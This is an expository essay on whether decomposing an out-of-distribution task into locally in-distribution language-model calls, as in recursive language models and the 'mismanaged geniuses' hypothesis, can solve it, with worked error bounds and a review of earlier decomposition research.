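# Locally in-distribution subtasks: can splitting an unfamiliar task into familiar model calls solve it?

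## What does it mean for a task or a model call to be out of distribution?

A language model is a program that reads a text and writes a continuation of it. Developers train it on a huge stock of examples, and it works most reliably on inputs that resemble them. One proposed way to handle an unfamiliar task, without changing the model, is to have a program split the task into familiar pieces, send each piece to the model separately, and combine the answers. In their essay *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (April 2026) argue along these lines that existing models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities. Their argument depends on what "familiar" means, and machine learning defines this in terms of probability.

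A *model call* is one run of a language model that takes one input text and produces one output text. The call's *context* is all the text the model can read during the call, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and what it has already written. Developers measure the context's length in tokens, which are words or word fragments. The *training distribution* is the probability distribution over inputs and tasks across all stages of the model's training. An input or task is *in distribution* if it is likely under the training distribution, and *out of distribution* if it is very unlikely or impossible.

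Whether an input is "likely" depends on what kind of input it is, not on whether the model has seen the exact text before. Almost any page of text is new word for word, including pages that models handle easily. A sum of two six-digit numbers is a familiar kind of question for a model with plenty of practice in such sums, even if those two numbers never occurred together in its training. Someone therefore has to decide how finely to sort inputs into kinds and how to measure resemblance.

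### Unlikely and impossible

The *support* of the training distribution is the set of inputs or tasks to which it gives a probability above zero. In theory, the line between a tiny probability and none at all is sharp. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treat a language model as if it inferred, from the worked examples in its prompt, which of its training tasks the user has in mind. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a task *t* after the examples is proportional to

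π(*t*) × p(examples | *t*),

where π(*t*) is the probability of the task in training. If π(*t*) is one in a billion, enough good examples can still bring the weight close to one. If it is zero, the product stays zero however many examples the user supplies. A real model need not obey this rule, and the proofs keep the idealised predictor and the actual model apart. Tong and colleagues also point out that an instruction can have a positive probability so small that the model never learns what it goes with, which makes it unsupported in effect.

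An input can be outside the support of the training data even if all its words are common there, because a word may never have been paired with the meaning the user intends. One of their examples is "revert", which a speaker of Indian English may use to mean "reply". The word may be common in the programming text that a model trained on, where it means "undo", but never appear there as an instruction to draft a reply.

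In natural language, it is hard to establish that a combination of words has zero probability. Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, studied contexts whose parts are each common but whose combination is not. For artificial languages, they generated all the training text with a small automaton and made the combination impossible by appending a symbol that the automaton could not produce at that point. For English, Finnish and Mandarin, they could only make it improbable, so they picked common words to which a trained model gave a probability below 1 in 198. One of their illustrations, "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate", comes from a text published in 2013, even though it seems like a sequence that would have zero probability.

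An out-of-distribution input is not necessarily one that the model gets wrong. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure the gap between training and test inputs by the total variation distance Δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If no single error can cost more than *B*, their theorem caps the expected loss on test inputs at

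training loss + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as training examples accumulate.

Once Δ reaches one half, this cap is at least *B*, the worst possible loss, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Only an experiment can show how the model performs this far from its training data. Sometimes it performs well. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) trained only on problems of at most four reasoning steps also solved longer ones, in tests of up to eleven steps. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that language models in general have some resilience to mild shifts but lose performance abruptly under severe ones, such as a change of language or highly specialised jargon.

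### Too long, newly combined, or missing something

A task can be unfamiliar because it is longer than anything in training. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The rule to learn is "a block of zeros, then a block of ones of the same length". The learner sees every string of up to four binary digits, each labelled by whether it follows the rule, and only 01 and 0011 do. Memorising those two strings fits the training data as well as the real rule does, but a learner that does so will wrongly reject 000111. The extra length may also be in the computation rather than the question. In the paper's experiments, a short arithmetic expression can require a very long computation.

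A task may also be out of distribution because it combines familiar skills in a new way. For *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote training problems on the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, on the roots of a polynomial. The matching test problem asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, which requires both skills at once. Sun and colleagues deliberately left out problems that can be solved by applying one skill after the other, so their combinations should be harder to split than, say, a request to translate a report and then shorten it.

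A task may also need knowledge or an operation that training did not supply. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison quotes the standing instructions that the AI company Anthropic gives its model Claude Opus 5. They include a notice about export controls and a suspension of access to some of the company's models. These events happened after the end of the model's training data, so the notice is the model's only source for them. Without the notice or a search tool, the call would not contain this information.

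Whether a task is a new combination of familiar operations or includes an unfamiliar one depends on the model's training. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with small models trained on two operations on strings of letters. One moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPLE becomes PPLEA. Suppose the test applies the second operation twice in a row. This is a new combination of familiar operations if the model was trained on the second operation only together with the alphabet shift, but the operation itself is unfamiliar if the training covered only the alphabet shift.

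Zhao and colleagues count a change of format as a separate kind of shift. It can occur together with any of the others. Format matters when a program splits a task, because the program writes the text around each piece. A short, ordinary question inside an odd template may be less familiar to the model than the user's original request.

### Which model, and on what date

For the small models in these experiments, the researchers know the training distribution because they made it. To get this certainty, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds typos to the test inputs. Because the model reads text one character at a time and has no other training data, a typo is new to it.

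This is not possible with frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September 2026, describes the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Such descriptions are normal for the industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of AI developers, found companies most opaque about their training data and training computation. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the new edition also added indicators and companies, so the two averages are not fully comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* called the entire industry "systemically opaque" on training data.

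The training distribution also includes inputs from after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages usually include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Many of the inputs at this stage contain what the model's earlier steps produced, such as half-finished programs, error messages and search results. If a developer includes tasks in which the model has to divide work among further model calls, deciding how to split a task becomes familiar to that model, and an outsider may have no way of knowing this.

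Whether a task is out of distribution depends on the model and its date. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data end in August 2023 for Claude Opus 3, August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The essay by Zhang and colleagues is dated 10 April 2026, so a question about it requires knowledge that Fable 5 lacks but may be in distribution for Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have the same cutoff but may have been trained differently after pretraining. Developers also filter data out, so a newer model's distribution need not contain all of an older one's. For frontier models, calling a task out of distribution is usually an informed guess.

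### One log, counted in two ways

Suppose a company's support staff describe customers' problems in a log of about a million tokens. A manager wants to know how many entries report a failed payment. The staff phrase this in dozens of ways, so a keyword search would miss many of these entries, and a language model has to read the log entries instead.

The direct method is a single model call with the question and the whole log in its context. The log is about as long as current models can take. It would nearly fill the one-million-token context window that Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Counting scattered items across a text that long may well be rare in training, even if counting them across a few pages is common.

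The alternative is a *decomposed program*, a system that divides a task among several model calls and combines their outputs, with code, further calls or both. In this case it works as follows:

1. The *root call*, the model call that decides how the task is split, receives the question, the length of the log and a few sample entries. It writes a short piece of code.
2. The code cuts the log between entries into forty pieces of about 25,000 tokens and puts the same question in front of each.
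3. Forty *sub-calls*, model calls that each handle one piece of the task, read one piece each and return one number.
4. The *combining step*, the code or model call that turns the outputs of the sub-calls into the final answer, is here a line of code that adds forty numbers.

A programmer could also fix the split in advance, without a root call. In a *recursive language model* (RLM), a design that several teams have tested on long inputs, the model chooses the split. An RLM stores the input as a variable in a coding environment, where a model writes code to inspect the input and call models on parts of it.

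The *induced distribution* is the distribution of inputs that a decomposed program sends to a given call when it runs. For the sub-calls above, it consists of 25,000-token stretches of support log, each with a question in front. It depends on the program as much as on the task. For example, if the code cut the log every 25,000 tokens regardless of where entries end, many sub-calls would receive text that starts or ends mid-sentence. A program is *locally in distribution* when the input to each of its calls is in distribution, whether or not the whole task is. In the log example, this condition applies to all forty-one calls, including the root call.

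Splitting the log only addresses its length. If the staff write in abbreviations that no other company uses, a 25,000-token piece is as unfamiliar in that respect as the full million-token log.

### Steps in one context, steps in many

A model can divide the work without dividing the context. In the single call, it could go through the log one stretch at a time and write down a subtotal for each before it answers. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes into one growing context before it answers. When the model writes the fortieth subtotal, its context contains the entire log and the thirty-nine earlier subtotals, and any of this text can affect what it writes next. *Context isolation* means giving a sub-call only its own piece of the task and returning only its answer. The fortieth sub-call then receives a question and its own stretch of the log, but not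 the other counts.

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) implement isolation with just two operations. When the model writes a subproblem between two special "call" markers, the system pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only the subproblem. When the model writes an answer between "return" markers, the system discards the new context and appends only the answer to the paused one. These calls can be nested to any depth.

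They call this a recursive model, but despite the similar name, its basic version lacks the coding environment of an RLM. Its root context would therefore have to hold all million tokens of the log because, as Yang, Srebro and Li note, recursion cannot make a context shorter than the input a call must read. An RLM stores the log outside the context as a variable, so its root call can work from a few sample lines. Sub-calls are also not always fully isolated. In one variant of the recursive model, every sub-call sees the original problem as well as its own piece, which would put the whole log into all forty contexts.

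The later paper by Yang and colleagues gives the example add(square(double(2)), 1), with only the last digit kept at each step. Doubling gives 4, squaring gives 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A chain of thought records all of this in one sequence, which grows with every function wrapped around the expression until it is longer than any sequence in training. With isolation, the context that works out double(2) starts from that expression alone, whether the surrounding expression has three functions or three hundred.

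## What is the argument for splitting, and who has made it?

The argument for splitting extends the double(2) example to tasks in general. It has five premises:

1. A model call is reliable when its input is in distribution.
2. The whole task, as the input to a single call, is out of distribution.
3. Some decomposed program solves the task using only calls whose inputs are in distribution.
4. Choosing that program is itself an in-distribution task for the root call.
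5. The combining step is reliable.

The conclusion is that a system in which the model chooses how to split the task will solve it, even though the same model would be unreliable at solving it in one call.

For the support log, the argument looks strong, because cutting up a file with code, counting the entries in one piece and adding up the counts all look routine. The premises are harder to accept for other tasks. Premise 3 is only that a suitable program exists, which is easy to grant for any task with a known algorithm, because a programmer can make each step very simple. Premise 4 is the further claim that the model can find the program. The conclusion that the system succeeds does not depend on premise 2, which only gives the reason for splitting, since a single call would already be reliable on a familiar task.

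### Where the premises can fail

Under Premise 1, calls are reliable but can still fail. In a program with hundreds of calls, even a small error rate per call can make the final answer wrong.

Premise 1 can also become true by definition. The term "locally in-distribution" comes from Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the newest technical version of the argument. They explain in a footnote that they use "in-distribution" colloquially for prompts to which models can reasonably respond. They tested whether sub-calls met this standard by measuring how often the sub-calls were right, and did not trace whether similar prompts occurred in training. In this loose sense, premise 1 means only that models do well on inputs they do well on, and the argument no longer explains why splitting works. If "in distribution" refers to the training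 distribution, premise 1 is a factual claim that could be false.

According to Premise 2, a single call fails because the task is unfamiliar, but there are other possible causes. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) tested models on several tasks in one prompt. Accuracy on the individual tasks fell, and the models wrote fewer reasoning tokens per task as the number of tasks grew, even without a set limit. Splitting could therefore help just by getting the model to do more computation on each piece, even if the whole task was familiar.

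Premise 3 fails if a task can't be split into familiar pieces, for example because each step depends on all the others, or because the task requires a fact that no call can supply. It can also fail while a program is running, if a mistake or an odd phrase in one call's output makes an otherwise familiar input to a later call unfamiliar.

Premise 4 is probably the hardest to satisfy, since splitting a hard problem well may take most of the effort needed to solve it. Premise 5 is safe to assume when the combining step is code that adds up numbers. But that step may instead be a model call that has to reconcile forty written reports, and its input could be as unfamiliar as the original task.

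### The mismanaged geniuses hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab give the fullest general statement of the argument in an April 2026 essay. They note that frontier models outperform the brightest people at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, yet struggle with long, repetitive reasoning tasks that seem easy to humans. They ask whether this is due to the models or to how people use them. Their "mismanaged geniuses hypothesis" is that existing frontier models are "severely underutilized" because people make poor use of individual model calls.

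A decomposed program written by hand contains its author's guess about how to divide one kind of task, and it often breaks when the task or the model changes. As a result, people may misjudge what models can do. When a model plays a video game badly, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have put in the effort to build a good program around it.

Zhang, Li and Khattab include premises 3 and 4 in one interpretation of their hypothesis. They hold that existing models are already good enough for a general system that solves out-of-distribution problems while giving each model call only in-distribution inputs. They add that splitting the task must itself be in distribution. In support, they point to coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in which one model plans a job and passes parts of it to others. The plans tend to be intuitive, and a model can outline an approach to a problem without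 knowing the exact solution. This is decent evidence for software projects, since people have written a lot about how to divide them up, but weaker evidence for tasks that nobody has written a plan for.

The essay proposes two lines of research. One is to define the space of splits that a model can express. In many agent systems, the root call has to write a separate request for each sub-call, so it cannot divide a long input into arbitrarily many pieces. In an RLM it can write a loop, so the same few lines of code can start forty sub-calls or forty thousand. According to Zhang, Li and Khattab, the effect of choosing this space grows exponentially with depth, the number of levels at which calls can start further calls. If each call can start ten others, three levels reach a thousand pieces and six reach a million. A larger space makes premise 3 easier to satisfy, but it may make premise 4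 harder because it also contains more bad splits.

The other line of research trains models to split tasks. Zhang, Li and Khattab expect this to take far fewer resources than further scaling, because the correct splits are "likely already within the distribution of what LMs can generate", so reinforcement learning would only need to make them more frequent. They give the example of a small model whose accuracy on a long retrieval test rose from almost zero to 100% after training on a shorter, easier version.

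This claim about training is weaker than premise 4. It requires only that the model can produce a good split, perhaps once in a thousand attempts, whereas premise 4 requires that the request to split a task is a familiar input, on which the model is therefore reliable. So premise 4 may be false of a model today even if the essay is right about training. A follow-up post, Zhang and Khattab's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, suggests that this happens. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone on a reasoning test, and it needed tips on splitting in its prompt to reach 65.6% as an RLM.

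### A modest claim and a strong one

The modest claim in the essay is that splitting a task can make the input to each call more familiar, and so reduce errors. Researchers can test this one task at a time. The strong claim is that existing models are enough for the next leap in capabilities, which requires premises 3, 4 and 5 to hold for those models across a wide range of important tasks. Zhang, Li and Khattab also claim that learning to combine calls is a much more efficient way to handle those tasks than scaling up the models. A program that counts failed payments correctly would support the modest claim but would be very little evidence for the strong one. The essay presents the strong claim as a hypothesis, and its only experiment is the retrieval test.

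Seven months later, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab made the more limited claim that training models inside RLMs and similar programs can make better use of computing power. Without such programs, they argue, every new domain will need its own training data, even if the model can already solve all the subproblems. Their results also show that the trained models are far from having a general ability to split tasks. They trained two models to work as RLMs on short practice tasks, then tested them on eight harder benchmarks that did not directly share the structure of those tasks. The average score rose by 7 points for the weaker model and only 2.4 points for the stronger one.

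Yang and colleagues give a different argument for a version of the modest claim. A model that reads its whole chain of thought can learn shortcuts from text outside the current subproblem. For example, if an intermediate value happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, the model can learn to copy it. Context isolation hides that value from the call. The shortcut does no harm on problems from the training distribution, and in their theory isolation has at most a marginal advantage there. If they are right, splitting should improve accuracy mainly on unfamiliar tasks, and a test on familiar ones could easily miss the benefit.

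### Earlier versions of the idea

The main parts of the argument are older than the hypothesis. In the earlier systems, people supplied the split, or examples and rules for producing it. Zhang, Li and Khattab want the model to do this instead.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, studied a small neural network that learns to carry out procedures such as sorting. At each step, the network reads a few values from a scratch pad and chooses which subprogram to run next. It also has a hidden state, an internal memory of its previous steps, which the system resets to zero whenever a subprogram starts. In ordinary bubble sort, one subprogram loops over the whole array, so on a long array its hidden state goes through many more steps than it did in training. Cai and colleagues rewrote the training examples so that a subprogram handled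 one step and then called itself to do the rest, which kept each call short regardless of the array's length.

Both versions of the network learned bubble sort from 100 examples with arrays of at most two numbers. On arrays of 90 numbers, the recursive version sorted all 30 test arrays correctly and the ordinary version sorted none. The results were the same for quicksort on arrays of 70 numbers, after training on four examples. Cai and colleagues also tried a bubble sort in which only one of the three loops was recursive. Its accuracy was 23% on arrays of three numbers and zero on arrays of eight or more, which fits the requirement that every call should receive a familiar input. Recursion was not necessary for addition, where the ordinary network also handled numbers of up to 5,000 digits after training on numbers of up to three digits.

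Recursion also let Cai and colleagues prove that the network was correct. Each call is short, so it can receive only a finite number of input sequences. They identified these sequences, checked the network on all of them, and could then guarantee correct results on inputs of any length. This is much stronger than premise 1, because it replaces a general expectation of reliability with a complete check. They note that the method is infeasible when there are too many possible inputs to check, as with handwritten digits or speech. The same problem arises with ordinary language.

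Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020), in *Text Modular Networks*, applied splitting to questions about written passages. Their system sends simpler questions to an existing model, trained on the SQuAD dataset to pick out short answers from a passage, and leaves the arithmetic to a calculator. To find out how many years the services sector took to rebound, the system asks what year the sector rebounded (2003) and when it started "to take a dip" (2002), then subtracts. The original question doesn't mention a dip. To produce such wording, the researchers trained a question writer on SQuAD's own questions, and kept only the sub-questions to which the existing model gave the intended answer. Phrasing each piece like the training data of the model that has to answer it gave them a practical way to meet premise 3.

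They tested the system on DROP, a set of reading questions that often need arithmetic, using only the kinds of question it could handle. It scored 87.9 on F1, which measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one, while a leading model that did not split the questions scored 91.6. On slightly altered questions, the system that split them did better, scoring 63.3 against 56.2. We would expect this if splitting mostly helps with unfamiliar inputs, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

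The choice of sub-questions was a weak point. The system normally searched through several possible splits, and its score on DROP fell from 87.9 to 60.2 when it took only the most likely sub-question at each step. Often the existing model could not answer that sub-question, but a different split would have worked. Khot, Khashabi and colleagues attributed 53.3% of the errors they analysed on DROP to the split and 33.3% to the components that answered the sub-questions.

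By 2022, a single language model could do both the splitting and the solving without extra training. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) wrote one prompt with examples of how to split a problem and another with examples of how to solve the pieces in order. They tested this method on SCAN, a set of artificial commands that a system has to translate into actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK.

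The hardest version of SCAN has training commands that produce up to 22 actions and test commands that produce up to 48. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) gives 20.8% as the best previous result for a system that generated the actions with a neural network. It also notes that about 80% of the test commands contain a pattern like "walk around left thrice", which is missing from the training set because it takes 24 actions by itself. The test therefore requires new combinations as well as longer outputs.

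*Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) splits the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice", which the model translates one after another. SCAN's grammar has only 20 rules, so eight examples were enough to teach the splitting. With those and 14 translation examples, code-davinci-002 got 99.7% of the long commands right. With a chain of thought and only the 14 translation examples, it got 16.2%. SCAN dates from 2018, so it may have been in the model's training data, but this would hardly explain such a large gap between two prompts for the same model.

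In seven of the 13 failures, the model treated "after" as if it meant "and". In one of these, it translated both halves of the command correctly and then put them in the wrong order, which is a failure of premise 5. The same weakness appeared when Zhou and colleagues asked the model to join the last letters of a list of words. On lists of twelve words, splitting raised accuracy from 31.8% to 74.0%, and most of the remaining errors came from dropping or adding a letter while joining.

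The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where least-to-most prompting scored 62.39% and chain of thought 60.87%. When people split the problems by hand, the model could solve almost all of the ones it had missed. For those problems, premise 3 seems to have been true and premise 4 false. This did not surprise Zhou and colleagues, who thought that someone who has broken a mathematics problem into pieces they can solve has essentially solved it. They also found that examples of splitting rarely carry over to another domain. For instance, a prompt that shows how to split mathematics problems does not help with a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

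Least-to-most prompting does not isolate contexts, because each prompt includes the earlier pieces and their answers, and in the mathematics example the last piece is the original question. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) instead gave each kind of piece its own prompt and examples. One of their tasks was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a name and join these letters. They used separate prompts to list the words, write out the letters of each word with their positions, pick the right letter and join the results. For comparison, they wrote the same procedure as one long chain of thought. The separate prompts were more accurate, and they stayed close to 100% on names of four and five words, although the examples of the full task used only three-word names. Because the procedure was the same, this is better evidence for isolation than a comparison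 with an ordinary chain of thought. However, the separate prompts had room for more varied examples of each step, which may account for part of the difference.

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues also used recursion to split long inputs into parts short enough for the model to handle. To reverse a list, their program kept halving it until each part had at most three items, had the model reverse each part, and joined the results in the opposite order. On longer lists, this worked much better than a chain of thought. Writing the whole recursive procedure into one context failed because the text became too long and convoluted.

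Some of their improvements came simply from extracting answers more reliably. On GSM8K, they added a separate call just to read the final answer from a finished chain of thought, and the score rose from 36% to 50.6%. The previous method had looked for the words "answer is" and missed answers phrased differently.

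## What must be true for the argument to hold?

The five premises require reliable calls and familiar inputs, but they don't specify how reliable or how familiar. How familiar an input has to be depends on the model's overall error rate, the number of calls the program makes, and how well one direct call would do on the same task. Some arithmetic shows how these quantities trade off. Two theorems from 2026 are then relevant to whether a suitable split exists and how much computation it takes to run.

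### From training error to error inside a program

Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of an input *x* under the training distribution, and *Q*(*x*) for its probability under the induced distribution, which is how often the program sends *x* to the call. Let *e*(*x*) be the chance that the model gets *x* wrong. Suppose that no input is more than *c* times as likely in the program as in training, so that *Q*(*x*) ≤ *c* × *P*(*x*) for every *x*. Then the call's average error in the program is

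Σ *Q*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) ≤ *c* × Σ *P*(*x*) × *e*(*x*) = *c* × training error,

where Σ adds up over all possible inputs. Statisticians call *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) the density ratio, and *c* is a ceiling on it. The training error here is the average error on fresh inputs from the training distribution. A model's score on the very examples it trained on could be lower, since it may have memorised some of them.

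If the training error is 0.0001 and *c* is 50, the call is wrong at most 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 of the time. For a program with 20 such calls, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the calls' separate chances, 20 × 0.005 = 0.1, even if the errors aren't independent. If a call's input depends on earlier answers, *Q* only has to describe the inputs the call receives when those answers are right, because the sum already includes the cases where one was wrong.

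The calculation assumes that the right answer to an input is the same in the program as in training. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes this as covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and output does not. The assumption fails for the user who writes "revert" to mean "reply", so a small *c* does not help in that case.

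The bound is also a worst case. The error grows by the full factor of 50 only if the model's mistakes all fall on the inputs that the program sends unusually often. If the mistakes are spread evenly over all inputs, the error stays at 0.0001 whatever *c* is.

This bound can be useful where the one from Zhao and colleagues, which adds a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, guarantees nothing. Suppose a program sends only one kind of input, which makes up 2% of the training data, and inputs within that kind appear in the same relative proportions as in training. The total variation distance is then 0.98, which is too large for their bound to be useful. But *c* is only 50, and the training error is so low that multiplying it by 50 still gives a density-ratio bound of 0.005.

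The same example shows how strict *c* = 50 is. All the inputs that a program sends to a call must together have a probability of at least 1/50, or 2%, in training. Few kinds of input make up that much of everything a general-purpose model was trained on. It is more sensible to compare, say, the program's counting questions with the counting questions in training. This can make *c* much smaller, but the relevant training error is then the one on counting questions, which may be far higher than the model's overall error.

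### When *c* is infinite or unknown

If the program sends an input that has zero probability in training, no finite *c* satisfies the condition. The model's training error would be the same whether it was always right or always wrong on that input, because the average gives the input no weight. Tong and colleagues similarly point out that the training objective does not constrain a model's predictions for prompts outside the support. When *c* is infinite, this argument therefore offers no guarantee, but the model may still be right.

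The guarantee can still be useful if a few inputs exceed the limit *c*. If a fraction δ of the program's inputs do, the model at worst gets all of them wrong, so the call's error is at most δ + *c* × training error. With δ = 0.002 and the numbers above, the bound is 0.007 per call and 0.14 for 20 calls.

Outsiders don't know *P* for a frontier model, so they cannot calculate *c*. Estimating *c* from samples is also difficult. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes the standard correction for distribution shift, which multiplies the loss on each training input by the density ratio to estimate the loss on the new distribution. It notes that this correction can be fragile even when the shift seems minor. Large ratios make it more fragile because a few rare training examples then dominate the estimate.

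A developer can make *c* small by training on the program's own inputs. If a fraction α of the new training distribution comes from the program, each of the program's inputs is at most 1/α times as likely in the program as in that distribution, so a 2% share guarantees *c* ≤ 50. This is one reason to expect that training models inside RLMs would help. But the model must also reach a low error on the new training distribution, and the guarantee covers only programs that send the model similar inputs.

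There is a further gap between this bound and how developers train language models. They usually minimise log loss, a penalty based on the probability that the model gives to the correct text, and not the rate of wrong answers. Tong and colleagues derive a version for this case. If Δ is the average log loss in excess of the best possible predictor's, the average error in the model's output probabilities under the new distribution is at most

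√(*c* × Δ / 2).

With *c* = 50 and Δ = 0.0001, this is 0.05, ten times the earlier figure. Over 20 calls, the errors could add up to 1, so there is no guarantee. Because of the square root, a low training loss is much less reassuring than an equally low rate of wrong answers.

### Break-even with one direct call

A program can have reliable calls and still do worse than a single call on the whole task. Suppose it makes *k* calls, each is right with probability *a*, the errors are independent, and any error makes the final answer wrong. The program then succeeds with probability *a*^*k*. With 100 calls, it succeeds about 37% of the time if each call is 99% accurate, but only about 5% of the time if each is 97% accurate. A single direct call that succeeds 10% of the time would therefore be worse than the first program but better than the second.

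The program does as well as the direct call when *a*^*k* equals the direct call's success rate *d*, so each call needs an accuracy of *d*^(1/*k*). The table gives the corresponding maximum error rate per call.

| Calls in the program | Direct call succeeds 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10.9% | 3.4% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.69% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.069% | 0.011% |

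Splitting is therefore easiest to justify when the direct call almost always fails. If the direct call succeeds nine times in ten, a program with 100 calls matches it only if each call fails no more than about once in a thousand times.

The table also shows that cutting a task into very small pieces requires each call to be much more reliable. Suppose the entries in the support log average 100 tokens, so the million-token log has about 10,000 of them. With one entry per sub-call, every input would be short and ordinary, but getting the exact count more than 10% of the time would require an error rate below 0.023% per call. With forty pieces of 25,000 tokens, the error rate could be as high as 5.6%. The smaller pieces therefore help only if they lower the error rate per call by more than a factor of 200. They may well do so, since judging one entry is much easier than counting over many pages,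 but their familiarity alone doesn't show that they do.

Two of the assumptions can make the estimate too pessimistic. If the manager would accept a count that is off by two or three, a few wrong sub-counts do no harm. And if errors tend to occur together, the program's chance of success can be higher than the product of the calls' individual chances. With 100 calls that each have a 0.99 probability of being right, the probability that all are right could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, depending on how the errors are related.

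So far, the calculation assumes that the split is correct. If the root call finds a correct split with probability *s*, the program's success rate becomes *s* × *a*^*k*. With 100 calls at 0.99 each, *s* must be above 0.27 for the program to beat a direct call that succeeds 10% of the time. With calls at 0.97, the program does worse than the direct call even if the split is always correct. A wrong split could still lead to the right answer by luck, but this would rarely change the comparison much.

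The density-ratio bound cannot replace a measurement of *d*. When the whole log is in one context, *c* may be too large to give a useful bound on the direct call's error. The direct call may still do well, so a bound of 0.1 on the program's error does not show that the program is better.

### Executing a task that has zero probability

Tong, Zeng and Zhang apply this kind of reasoning to the extreme case of a task that never occurs in training. Their idealised predictor, which infers the task from examples, can never identify a task with zero probability. We can avoid this problem by not requiring the predictor to identify the whole task.

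Suppose the task consists of *K* operations in a row, each of which does occur in training. At each step, the program sends the model a familiar instruction for one operation, *N* worked examples of it, and the current intermediate result, or state. The model returns the next state, which the program inserts into the next prompt. Tong and colleagues show in their Theorem 4.2 that, once *N* is large enough, the final error is at most the sum over all steps *k* of

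β*ₖ* × *e*^(−α*ₖN*) + ε*ₖ*.

The first part bounds the chance that the idealised predictor gets the step wrong because it has not yet identified the operation. The rate α*ₖ* depends on how well each example separates the intended operation from others. For instance, "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both "capital" and "largest city", so they don't show whether the answer for the United States should be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney" fits only "largest city". The factor β*ₖ* covers difficulties that do not depend on *N*, such as how rare the operation was in training. The last part, ε*ₖ*, is the gap between the real model and the idealised predictor.

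For a plan of 20 steps with β = 10, α = 1 and ε = 0.001 at every step, eight examples per step give a bound of 0.067 + 0.02 = 0.087. With sixteen examples, the first term is nearly zero, but the 0.02 remains. More examples can make the operation clear without necessarily making the model better at carrying it out.

If a plan has 100 times as many steps, keeping the first part of the bound the same takes only about five more examples per step, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of *K*. But keeping the second part the same requires ε to be 100 times smaller. So for long tasks, the real model's accuracy on each operation soon becomes the limiting factor, as in the break-even calculation.

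The proof bounds the chance of a first mistake. If every earlier step was right, the program is in a correct state, and the assumptions limit the chance of an error at the next step. Adding these limits over all the steps gives the bound. The model's behavior after a mistake doesn't matter, because the run already counts as a failure in the proof and recovering later could only improve the result. Tong and colleagues describe this as a standard composition argument. Their contribution is to connect it to the support of the training distribution.

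### What the theorem assumes

The argument's most important assumption is that someone supplies a correct split into supported operations. Tong and colleagues treat finding that split as a separate problem, but they show how to include it in the bound. If the planner fails to produce a suitable split with probability at most ξ, and the execution error after a suitable split is at most *B*, the total chance of failure is at most ξ + (1 − ξ) × *B*. For example, if the planner fails 30% of the time, a bound of 0.087 on execution error becomes an overall bound of 0.36. *B* must also hold for the splits the planner picks, which could be harder to execute than the ones a researcher would use to measure *B*.

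The theorem also requires the error bound to hold at every correct intermediate state that the program can reach from any starting input, so a low average error is not enough. A model might add six-digit numbers correctly 99.99% of the time and still fail whenever a carry runs through all six digits, as in 999,999 + 1. If the program can reach that state, the bound for that step has to cover it. The density-ratio bound uses average error instead, but it requires a limit on how often the program reaches such states relative to how often they appear in training.

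The theorem also requires *N* examples. In its basic version, these are complete solutions of the unfamiliar task, with every intermediate state written out. A user who has these already knows how to split the task. Tong and colleagues mention a more realistic alternative, in which the program keeps a fixed bank of examples for each operation and reuses it across tasks. But the sub-calls in the support-log program receive only a question, with no worked examples. The theorem applies to sufficiently large *N*, without specifying how large, so it is of little use for such a program.

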